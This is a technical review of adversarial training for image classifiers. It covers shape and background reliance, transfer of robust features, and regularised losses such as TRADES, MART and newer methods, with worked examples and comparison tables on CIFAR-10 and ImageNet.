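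None of the networks in Burgert and colleagues' main comparison were adversarially trained, so their study can't show what such training changes. But it suggests that the shift from texture to shape reported in earlier results may be mainly a change of scale. If standard networks already use local shape, adversarial training may move them from small details of every kind, including small shapes, to large outlines.

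### Large outlines, small details and parts

That reading fits most of the evidence. Adversarially trained networks did better on blurred and black-and-white photographs, and usually on silhouettes, where large forms are enough to identify the object. They did worse when only fine detail remained, and most gained little or nothing on line drawings. A network can therefore rely more on outlines than on texture and still lose information about fine shape.

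Adversarially trained networks make better use of large outlines, but they seem neither better nor worse at using the arrangement of an object's parts. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of images from the same 16 square patches, which form, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other, so only the arrangement distinguishes the two. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both images correctly, which random guessing among the nine classes would achieve about once in 81 tries. Among adversarially trained networks, shape preference rose with the perturbation budget, but this score didn't change.

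There is less evidence on partial shapes. Cutting a photograph into four patches often leaves a deer's head or hindquarters intact, and on such images Zhang and Zhu's adversarially trained network scored 58.1%, compared with 75.6% for the undertrained one. The network may be worse at recognising an animal from one part, which would fit Chen and colleagues' finding of fewer part units in GoogLeNet. Alternatively, the false edges between patches may disturb a network that depends on outlines. Showing adversarially trained networks single parts in otherwise intact photographs, as in the test proposed earlier for robust datasets, would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone runs that test, it remains quite possible that a network that can recognise a deer's outline under any texture would miss the same deer when only its head is visible.

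## Do adversarially trained networks depend more on backgrounds, and how do they generalise?

Adversarially trained ImageNet networks usually lose more accuracy than standard ones when an object appears in front of an unexpected background. The effect is fairly consistent after training against l2 perturbations but patchy with l-infinity ones. The adversarially trained networks' features can still be better than standard ones for other purposes, and often help when reused for a new task.

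### How backgrounds help and mislead

Photographs of ships usually show water, so a classifier that identifies ships by the water will do well on ordinary test images and badly on a ship in dry dock. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured both effects on ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and fish. This dataset, ImageNet-9, is different from the low-resolution animal dataset of the same name that Springer and colleagues used.

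To measure how much backgrounds help a classifier, they covered the objects in the training photographs with strips of the surrounding background and trained a ResNet-50 on the altered photographs. It classified 49% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

To measure the harm, they cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. A ResNet-50 with standard training on ImageNet scored 82.3% when the new background came from a photograph of the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. The difference between the two scores, here 6.0 points, is the background gap. The rough edges left by cutting and pasting appear in both sets, so they can't explain the gap.

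### Why an attack can make backgrounds more useful

Researchers had often blamed adversarial vulnerability on misleading cues of this kind, which suggests that adversarial training should reduce their use. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that it can do the opposite. Their theory uses a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from features $X$:

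$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle+W .$$

$W$ is random noise. Core features, which stand for the object, determine $Y$ apart from this noise. Spurious features, which stand for things like the background, are correlated with the core ones but add no information to them, so the ideal weights $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ are zero for every spurious feature. An attacker can change the features by up to ε in the $l_p$ norm. If the features and the noise are normally distributed, the average squared error under the worst attack is

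$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\left(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\right)^2 .$$

Here $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical size of the error without an attack, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2\approx 0.36$. The term $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the furthest the attacker can move the prediction, with $1/p+1/q=1$. For an l1 attacker, $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the largest absolute weight. For an l2 attacker it is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and for an l-infinity attacker it is the sum of the absolute weights.

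Suppose a dataset has one core feature and three background features that nearly copy it. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or a weight of ¼ on each of the four features. Suppose also that spreading the weight raises the typical error from 0.1 to 0.2, because the copies are imperfect, and that the perturbation budget is 0.5.

| Attacker | Largest shift, core only | Largest shift, spread | Loss, core only | Loss, spread |
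|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| l2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| l-infinity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| l-infinity, background features three times as large | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

An l1 or l2 attacker has to divide a fixed budget among the features, so the output of a model that uses more features is harder to change. An l-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so spreading the weight across more features only adds error. The last row differs because a feature that is three times as large needs only a third of the weight, so the same change to it affects the output less.

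In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues found that larger l1 and l2 perturbation budgets shifted more weight to the spurious features. When they disrupted the correlation between core and spurious features, performance dropped more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones. With l-infinity attacks, weight shifted to the spurious features only if they had a larger scale than the core ones.

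The theory assumes that core and spurious features are entirely separate and that training data is unlimited. In its model, standard training puts no weight on the background, so adversarial training can only increase the use of the background or leave it at zero. This is unrealistic because real networks already use backgrounds after standard training, as the 6.0-point gap shows.

### Twenty robust networks on five benchmarks

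Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty published networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s. For each design, five networks were trained with l2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five with l-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The table compares them with standard networks of the same design.

| Benchmark | What changes | After l2 training | After l-infinity training |
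|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Background comes from a random class | Larger gap in 9 of 10 | Larger gap in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | Larger gap in 10 of 10 | Larger gap in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Noise on the object or the background | Relatively less sensitive to the object | Relatively less sensitive to the object |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Noise on core or other regions | Relatively less sensitive to core regions | No consistent change |
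| ObjectNet | Household objects in new settings and positions | Keep a smaller share of ImageNet accuracy | Keep a smaller share of ImageNet accuracy |

On ImageNet-9, they also divided each background gap by the network's accuracy with same-class backgrounds. This relative drop was 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with an l2 budget of 5 and 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds have a matching background. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer on this set and left the rest of each network unchanged, so a larger gap on Waterbirds means that the existing features made the background easier for the new layer to use.

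For RIVAL10 they used relative foreground sensitivity, a measure from Moayeri and colleagues' earlier paper on that dataset:

$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)} .$$

Here $a_{bg}$ is accuracy with noise on the background, $a_{fg}$ is accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ is the average of the two. A network that scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object has an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. If the scores are 75% and 65%, the RFS is half as large. The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average accuracy, so a network doesn't get a higher RFS just because it is more robust to noise in general.

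Salient ImageNet-1M uses a similar measure, but with all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of RIVAL10's ten. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that l-infinity training had no consistent effect there because backgrounds are a smaller-scale feature when there are many similar classes. With ten very different classes, it takes a large perturbation to change a water background into one associated with the wrong class, but with 1,000 classes a smaller one might be enough. This explanation fits the theory, though they didn't measure the scale of any background.

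The l2 results also held for wider networks and for five other designs. A WideResNet-50 trained with an l2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than that of its standard counterpart. Some l-infinity networks of the same design had smaller gaps than the standard one, which the theory can't explain.

### Could lower accuracy be the cause?

The robust ResNet-50 with the 18.9% drop has 56.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet, while the standard one has 75.8%. Less accurate networks may depend more on backgrounds whether or not they were adversarially trained. In Xiao and colleagues' results, MobileNet-v3, a small standard network, had 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet and a background gap of 13.6 points. This is a relative drop of 19.5%, slightly more than the robust ResNet-50's. But network design also matters, since EfficientNet-B0 was almost as accurate as the standard ResNet-50 and had about twice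 its background gap.

Moayeri and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by comparing ObjectNet with corrupted photographs. Corruptions such as noise and blur affect both the object and the background, so they preserve the correlation between the two. Accuracy on the corrupted photographs was a roughly constant share of ImageNet accuracy across networks, but the share for ObjectNet was lower in the robust networks.

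Comparing the share of accuracy that networks keep on ObjectNet helps, but a falling share isn't conclusive evidence that they depend more on backgrounds. If two networks each lose 40 points, one that starts at 80% keeps half its accuracy and one that starts at 60% keeps a third. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so backgrounds may not explain the whole loss. An undertrained standard ResNet-50, like the control that Zhang and Zhu used for texture, would be a better comparison.

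The RIVAL10 results are the best evidence that lower accuracy is not the whole explanation. In the earlier study, Moayeri and colleagues trained a new final layer for the ten classes on top of each network, and all the networks scored above 90% on unaltered photographs. Adversarially trained ResNets still had the lowest average RFS of any group. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers painted the backgrounds grey.

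In that study, the size of the training budget hardly affected RFS, whereas the later study found that RFS fell as the l2 budget grew. The earlier study also found that saliency maps, which highlight the regions that most influence a prediction, overlapped with the object about as much in robust networks as in standard ones, but these maps may be too crude to show the difference.

### When l-infinity training reduces the problem

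*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed l-infinity results. It studies classification instead of regression, and its standard classifier already uses the spurious feature. The core feature always matches the label, while the spurious one matches it with probability ζ. A feature's separability measures how far apart its values are for the two classes, relative to their spread.

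They train a classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data once, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then compare the two classifiers on balanced data, where the spurious feature does not predict the label. Perturbations in the l2 norm generally lowered accuracy on the balanced data. With l-infinity perturbations, accuracy rose over a wide range of settings if the spurious correlation was moderate. If the correlation was very strong, accuracy rose only when the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one.

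Another invented example shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose the core feature averages 1.0 in the direction of the label and the spurious feature averages 0.4. An l-infinity attack that subtracts 0.2 from each leaves 0.8 and 0.2, so the spurious feature shrinks from 40% of the core feature's size to 25%. This makes it less useful to a classifier trained on these data. If the spurious feature averaged 1.6 instead, the same attack would increase it from 1.6 times the core feature's size to 1.75 times.

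Wang and colleagues got matching results when they recomputed the perturbations at every training step, as real adversarial training does. But they used only linear classifiers and artificial data with two features. They point out that separability is hard to measure in real images, so we don't yet know whether it explains why some l-infinity networks had larger background gaps than others.

### Differences between classes and training sets

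Using the background is sometimes reasonable. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, removed the backgrounds from 50 photographs of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell sharply for many classes, hardly changed for others, and rose for some. The background may be necessary evidence when an object is small or blurred.

They also examined inverse adversarial training, a variant that also perturbs images to make the network more confident in the correct label, then uses these confident predictions as targets. As these helpful perturbations grew, the network's attention shifted from the object to the background, more than in a network with ordinary adversarial training. So a perturbation can make the network more confident in the correct label by strengthening the background. However, this evidence comes from saliency maps, which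 had failed to separate robust from standard networks on RIVAL10.

Training data may matter more than the training method. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites a study that ranked ImageNet photographs by their spurious cues and reached that conclusion. Xiao and colleagues' results are consistent with it. A ResNet-50 trained only on photographs from their nine classes had a background gap of 14.3 points, more than twice that of the same design trained on all of ImageNet. In their tests, neither finer classes nor more images explained much of the difference. Adversarial training didn't shrink the gap. Training on objects pasted onto random backgrounds almost eliminated it, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%.

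### Why small images seemed to show the opposite

Zhao and colleagues' airplane pattern lost its scattered background pixels when the network learned from a robust dataset. This does not necessarily mean that robust features exclude the background, because broad areas of colour such as sky or water survive small perturbations and the network could still use them.

Moayeri and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial colour cue in CIFAR-10. They raised every value in one colour channel by 0.25, usually red for five of the classes and green for the other five, and trained ResNet-18s on these images using standard training. The test images also had the cue. Accuracy rose as the cue became more reliable, and it rose up to four times as much under attack as on clean images. A shift of 0.25 is eight times the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255, so an attacker with that budget can do little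 to hide it.

Natural colours can work in the same way. In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021) cite green, which is strongly correlated with the frog class in CIFAR-10, as an example of a robust feature that isn't a good one. The green could belong to the frog or to the leaves around it, and little in training would make a network distinguish the two.

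No one seems to have run the background-swapping tests on CIFAR-sized images. Shrinking the outlined RIVAL10 photographs to 32 by 32 pixels would make this fairly easy.

### Reusing robust features for new tasks

Transfer learning adapts a network trained on one dataset to another. The version that takes the least compute keeps the network's features fixed and trains only a new final layer. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) did this for twelve tasks in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, choosing the best l2 training budget for each. The robust networks scored higher than standard ones on all twelve, though by less than a quarter of a point on three of them.

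Terzi and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with a fixed l2 budget of 3 and got much less favourable results. The table shows accuracy on the five tasks that both groups tested.

| New task | Salman, standard | Salman, robust | Terzi, standard | Terzi, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 84.7% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 64.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 36.7% | 33.8% |
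| Car models | 44.5% | 51.4% | 50.1% | 40.5% |
| Flower species | 91.8% | 92.1% | 95.5% | 93.2% |

The robust network in the Terzi study also did better on photographed house numbers (76.9% against 50.5%) and worse on dog breeds (66.3% against 88.4%). Terzi and colleagues conclude that robust features help when the new task is far from the original one and hurt when it is close. The dog photographs, for instance, come from ImageNet itself.

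Salman and colleagues instead suggest that the results differ because some tasks need finer detail than others. A network trained to ignore changes of a given size will also miss differences of that size between two car models. Enlarging a CIFAR image to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a block of pixels, which makes the differences between CIFAR classes coarser and easier for a robust network to detect. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images of all twelve tasks to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the effect of the training budget became almost the same across tasks. Every task on which Terzi and colleagues' robust ImageNet network did better has small images, so resolution could account for much of the pattern they found.

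A difference in image size can't explain all of this. Terzi and colleagues also transferred networks trained on CIFAR-100 to datasets whose images were about as small as the original ones. The robust network did worse than the standard one on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset (74.5% against 80.2%), but better on house numbers (70.6% against 55.6%).

Retraining the whole network, where there is enough computing power to do so, removes most of the advantage. After this retraining, Salman and colleagues' robust networks scored higher on nine tasks, but by at most 3.0 points. They were also better at detecting objects and outlining each one. Insensitivity to texture probably isn't the main reason for the gains, because networks trained on images with randomised textures transferred less well on every task compared.

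These results are compatible with the background tests. Training a new final layer can reduce the weight given to features that mislead on the new task, but a finished classifier can't make that adjustment when the scene changes. Salman and colleagues also got their best results on ten of the twelve tasks with budgets about a tenth as large as the 1.0 and 3.0 that worked best on the CIFAR datasets. In Moayeri and colleagues' tests, the background gaps mostly grew with the budget, so mild adversarial training may improve the features for many tasks while adding little dependence on backgrounds.

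### Robustness in changed conditions

The resistance to attacks that networks gain from adversarial training can also weaken on unfamiliar images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *OODRobustBench* with 23 changes to the images and six kinds of attack that the networks hadn't met in training, and found that robustness generalised poorly. Across 706 networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a straight-line fit to robust accuracy on the ordinary test set predicted performance under such changes almost perfectly. Networks with higher robust accuracy on the ordinary test set therefore tend to do better under these changes too, but existing methods seem to differ little in how much of their robustness they keep.

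*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares 55 ImageNet networks and reports that, among networks with the same architecture, those more robust to adversarial attacks are less robust to natural changes in the images. Pre-training on more data, or without labels, considerably improved robustness to natural changes.

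## Can a regularised training loss recover the lost accuracy?

A better training loss can recover some of the lost accuracy. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the most successful recent method gains about four points of clean accuracy over plain adversarial training without losing robust accuracy. That is roughly a third of the clean accuracy such a network loses through adversarial training. Most of the other methods gain a point or two at best, and the best-known one, TRADES, usually lowers clean accuracy further on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues suggested regularised training mainly to help networks learn robust shape features, which is a separate question from accuracy.

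### TRADES and its weight

Plain adversarial training minimises a single term, the loss on attacked images. Regularised adversarial training usually has two terms, one that rewards correct answers on clean images and one that penalises the network for changing its answer under attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard version, TRADES, which won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

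They start by splitting a network's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

The natural error, $R_{\text{nat}}$, is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. The boundary error, $R_{\text{bdy}}$, is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can reverse within the budget. If a network misclassifies 15 clean images in 100 and an attack reverses 35 of the other 85, the two errors are 15% and 35%, and the error under attack is 50%. TRADES gives each part its own term, so that engineers can choose how much each one counts:

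$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \beta \sum_k p_k(x)\,\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')} .$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability the network gives class $k$, $y$ is the correct class, $x'$ is the attacked image and $\beta$ is the weight, usually 6. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. Unlike the attack in plain adversarial training, this one looks for the perturbation that makes the divergence largest, so the correct label appears only in the first term.

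Suppose a network that chooses between "deer" and "ship" gives a clean deer photograph probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the attacked version 0.5 and 0.5. The first term is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. The divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. With a weight of 1, the penalty is slightly smaller than the first term, but a weight of 6 raises it to 1.16, about five times the first term.

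Now suppose the network could instead give "deer" a probability of 0.65 on both versions. The penalty would disappear and the first term would rise to 0.43. With a weight of 1, the total would rise from 0.42 to 0.43, so training wouldn't favour the change. With a weight of 6, the total would fall from 1.38 to 0.43. A higher weight therefore makes the network's answers more stable but lowers its confidence on clean images. For images near a decision boundary, lower confidence can mean more mistakes.

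Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case in which the images are points on a line and the labels alternate in strips as wide as the perturbation budget. A classifier that follows the strips makes no mistakes on clean points, but an attacker can push every point into a strip with the other label. A classifier that labels every point positive is right half the time, with or without an attack. The solution approaches the first classifier as the regulariser's weight shrinks to zero, and the second as the weight grows without limit.

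In real networks, robust accuracy rises with the weight only up to a point. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a small ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 was most accurate under PGD with a weight of 9. With a weight of 15, its accuracy was 72.8% on clean images and 44.8% under PGD. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that the best weight for a ResNet-18 was between 6 and 8. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports the same pattern for a further penalty added to TRADES. As the weight of that penalty rose, clean accuracy fell moderately, while accuracy under AutoAttack improved until the weight reached 5, when it fell slightly.

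### MART

MART (2020), the next widely used loss, replaces the clean-image term with one for the attacked image that also lowers the probability of the most probable wrong label. It keeps the KL penalty but multiplies it by $1-p_y(x)$, so the penalty matters most for images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. For the deer photograph, the multiplier is 0.2, which cuts the penalty from 1.16 to 0.23.

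MART compares better with plain adversarial training under PGD than under stricter attacks. In tests by Wang, Ye and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, MART scored 53.6% under ten-step PGD and plain adversarial training scored 51.8%. Both scored 46.7% under AutoAttack, and MART's clean accuracy was five points lower.

### Invariance without conflicting gradients

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, blame the trade-off on two faults in how such penalties work. They start with a simple loss that rewards correct answers on both clean and attacked images and penalises the distance between the network's internal representations of the two, $z$ and $z'$.

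The first fault is gradient conflict, where a training step that reduces one term of the loss increases another. In the simple loss, the penalty and the classification terms pulled more than 40% of the parameters in opposite directions. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to the two ways training can shrink the distance between the clean and attacked representations. It can move the attacked representation towards the clean one, which removes the effect of the attack, or move the clean one towards the attacked one, which makes a good representation worse. The answer of 0.65 in the deer example involves both movements. Their remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats the clean representation as a fixed target so that the penalty moves only the attacked one.

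The second fault is in batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each internal output using its average and spread over the current batch of images. If an output averages 2 on clean images and 4 on attacked ones, a shared normalisation layer subtracts 3 from both, so neither group is centred on zero. Waseda and colleagues use separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images during training, and only the layers for attacked images at test time.

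The full loss is

$$\alpha\,L(x',y)+\beta\,L(x,y)+\gamma\,\text{dist}\big(h(z'),\,\text{sg}(z)\big),$$

where sg marks the stop-gradient and $h$ is a small extra network that predicts the clean representation from the attacked one, which steadies training. The first two weights adjust themselves. If the network classified 80% of clean training images correctly in the previous round, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.2.

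They added the two remedies separately to the simple loss to see what each contributes. The table gives results for ResNet-18 at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Remedy | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.9% | 46.5% | 60.2% | 19.7% |
| Stop-gradient | 82.5% | 45.2% | 61.6% | 20.2% |
| Separate normalisation | 84.4% | 48.0% | 62.4% | 22.5% |
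| Both | 85.5% | 49.3% | 67.0% | 22.3% |

Gradient conflict can't be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient alone raised the average cosine similarity between the gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, yet both accuracies fell. Separate normalisation raised both accuracies but left the similarity at 0.14. Waseda and colleagues explain that the stop-gradient lets clean and attacked representations drift further apart, which makes shared normalisation work even worse. That fits the last row, where the stop-gradient helps clean accuracy once each kind of image has its own normalisation layers.

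The finished network is only slightly more invariant than a plain adversarially trained one. The average similarity between clean and attacked representations was 0.945, compared with 0.942 for plain adversarial training and 0.969 for TRADES. The simple loss had the highest similarity, 0.9985, but much lower accuracy. So the gain probably comes more from learning better from clean and attacked images together than from invariance.

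The same remedies also improve TRADES. With both, its clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 rose from 81.3% to 85.6%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 48.5%. This version also has a classification term for attacked images, which may account for some of the improvement. LBGAT, an older method in which a second network with standard training supplies the targets, does about as well. Waseda and colleagues suggest that it works because using two separate networks avoids both faults. Their own method may not carry over directly to transformers, which don't use batch normalisation.

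### Robust Perception: steady changes in the scores

Wang and Liu think that adversarial training tries too hard to keep the scores identical on images that still fool the network. Their method, Robust Perception, keeps the usual loss on attacked images and adds a term that depends on a third image, $\tilde x$, partway between the clean image and the attacked one:

$$\left\lVert \frac{z(\tilde x)-z(x)}{\alpha}-\frac{z(x')-z(\tilde x)}{1-\alpha}\right\rVert^2 .$$

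Here $z$ is the network's list of class scores and $\alpha$ is how far the third image lies between the clean image and the attacked one, normally one half. Suppose the score for "deer" is 5 on the clean image and 1 on the attacked one. If the score is 3 at the halfway point, it falls at a steady rate and contributes zero to the term. If it is 4.5 there, it falls by 0.5 and then by 3.5. Dividing each fall by one half gives rates of 1 and 7, which differ by 6, so the score contributes 6², or 36. TRADES penalises a change in the network's answer even if it happens at a steady rate.

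Wang and Liu added the term to four existing methods on three datasets, with both the l-infinity and l2 norms. Clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack both rose in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain in clean accuracy was 3.2 points, on Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.2 points. In the other four comparisons, one figure rose and the other fell. Three of the falls were 0.15 points or less. The fourth was for MART on CIFAR-10, which lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.3 under AutoAttack.

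These gains don't confirm that too much training on failures caused the lost accuracy. Wang and Liu also prove that the ideal behind their regularisation term limits how sharply the scores can bend along the direction of the attack. Smoother scores might help even if the cause was something else.

### Robust Alignment: weaker attacks near the boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues blame the lost accuracy on attacking every image at full strength. They define a boundary image as one that the network classifies correctly, but misclassifies after a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. Reducing the perturbations of boundary images to that size during training, or removing them, hardly changed robust accuracy. Doing the same to the other images greatly reduced it. Part of this difference may be due to the size of the groups, since there are probably few boundary images.

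From this they conclude that full perturbations of boundary images teach the network little about robustness and complicate its decision boundary. Their method, published in April 2026, makes two changes. It attacks boundary images at only a tenth of the budget, and it adds a penalty based on two randomly cropped or flipped copies of each photograph, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$\text{JS}\Big(p\big(\beta x_1'+(1-\beta)x_2'\big),\ \beta\,p(x_1)+(1-\beta)\,p(x_2)\Big).$$

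JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL, and $\beta$ is now a random mixing proportion. If the network gives "deer" a probability of 0.9 on one clean copy and 0.7 on the other, it should give about 0.8 on an equal blend of the two attacked copies. The penalty applies only to photographs that the network classifies correctly. Wang, Ye and colleagues prove that the penalty discourages abrupt changes in the network's output, but their proof covers only perturbations that shrink towards zero.

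Compared with plain adversarial training on three datasets and two networks, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all six cases, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Clean accuracy rose in five cases, by up to 2.0 points, and fell by 0.06 points in the sixth. The advantage was much smaller over an older consistency method, which trains the network to give matching predictions on two attacked copies of an image. On ResNet-18, it was at most 0.3 points on either measure, about the same as the variation between training runs. On the larger network, clean accuracy was lower than with the older method on two of the three datasets.

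### Softer labels for hard images

Lee and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the memorisation of hard images. Their method changes the labels used in the loss but keeps the loss's form. For the first 90 rounds, the training program records how often the network misclassifies each clean image and converts this into a difficulty between 0 and 1. After that, it gives harder images less certain labels. For example, if the hardest image has a target of 0.8 for its correct class, an image with a difficulty of 0.5 has a target of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is split equally among the other nine classes.

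On a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 54.0%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 87.1%. Softening every label by the same amount raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, so it matters that the softening depends on difficulty. The method also improved robust accuracy on the other three datasets. Most changes in clean accuracy were under a point in either direction, but with TRADES on CIFAR-100 it rose from 60.8% to 63.3%.

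Lee and colleagues measured robustness with the adaptive attack A³ rather than AutoAttack, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the others. The choice of attack made a large difference on SVHN, where their method seemed to add 23.7 points under PGD but added only 6.8 under A³.

Another of their experiments suggests that memorising hard images doesn't cause the drop in clean accuracy. Removing the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images before adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.3%.

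The hard images contain useful information. Standard training on those 10,000 alone gave 77.6% clean accuracy, nearly as much as standard training on the easiest 10,000. Adversarial training on the same images gave only 19.9%. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that hard images lack robust features. If so, softer labels can limit the harm these images do to robustness but can't make the useful information in them robust.

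### Updating only a few parameters

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, leave the loss unchanged and restrict which parameters are trained. They start with a vision transformer that already classifies CIFAR-10 well and run one round of adversarial training to find the parameters with the largest gradients. In their 85-million-parameter ViT-B, the top 5% of parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total. They then continue adversarial training but update only the parameters with the largest gradients, which make up about 5% of the main layers and 3.6% of the whole network.

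The selected parameters matter for robustness. In a fully trained network, setting the top 5% to zero reduced accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% left it at 39.5%. But zeroing the top 5% also reduced clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so these parameters matter for clean accuracy too.

Sparse training usually lost more of the original network's 96.3% clean accuracy than full adversarial training did, despite the frozen parameters. Clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with full training on ViT-B and about five points lower on two other transformers. On those two, accuracy under AutoAttack was also more than two points lower. Clean accuracy tended to rise when training could change more parameters, from 81.5% with 1% of them to 82.7% with 7% and 85.0% with 100%.

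The method is better seen as a way to save memory than as a remedy for lost accuracy. Its peak memory use is 5.6 GiB, compared with 6.6 GiB for full training, although it takes just as long. On ViT-B, its clean and robust accuracy are both much better than those of LoRA, the usual way to adapt a large network by training a small number of added parameters.

### Comparing the results

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Only rows for the same network are comparable, and comparisons within one study are the most reliable. "Plain" means ordinary adversarial training with PGD.

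| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain | 83.8% | 42.4% | Waseda and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.3% | 48.5% | Waseda and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 82.2% | 47.8% | Waseda and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | Invariance regularisation | 87.8% | 49.0% | Waseda and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | Plain | 82.9% | 46.7% | Wang, Ye and colleagues |
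| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% | Wang, Ye and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 77.9% | 46.7% | Wang, Ye and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | Older consistency method | 83.4% | 47.7% | Wang, Ye and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | Robust Alignment | 83.7% | 47.9% | Wang, Ye and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | Robust Perception | 83.2% | 48.0% | Wang and Liu |
| ResNet-18 | Robust Perception with the consistency method | 84.1% | 49.0% | Wang and Liu |
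| ViT-B | Plain | 85.0% | 41.2% | Wang, Ding and Wang |
| ViT-B | Sparse fine-tuning | 82.6% | 41.6% | Wang, Ding and Wang |
| ViT-B | TRADES | 86.2% | 41.4% | Wang, Ding and Wang |
| ViT-B | TRADES with sparse fine-tuning | 87.0% | 41.0% | Wang, Ding and Wang |

Invariance regularisation, Robust Perception and Robust Alignment all improve both clean and robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 reached 95.1% clean accuracy with standard training, and plain adversarial training in the table falls 11 or 12 points below that. Invariance regularisation recovers about four of those points, while Robust Alignment recovers only 0.8 and Robust Perception 0.3. Robust Alignment is newer than Robust Perception, but Robust Perception combined with the consistency method beats it on both measures.

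Some methods improve either clean accuracy or robustness but lower the other. On ResNet-18, TRADES loses about three points of clean accuracy but gains robustness, and MART also lowers clean accuracy. On ViT-B, TRADES does slightly better than plain adversarial training on both measures. Sparse fine-tuning alone loses clean accuracy for a tiny gain in robustness, but combined with TRADES it gains clean accuracy and loses robustness. Softer labels for hard images mostly improve robustness and leave clean accuracy roughly unchanged.

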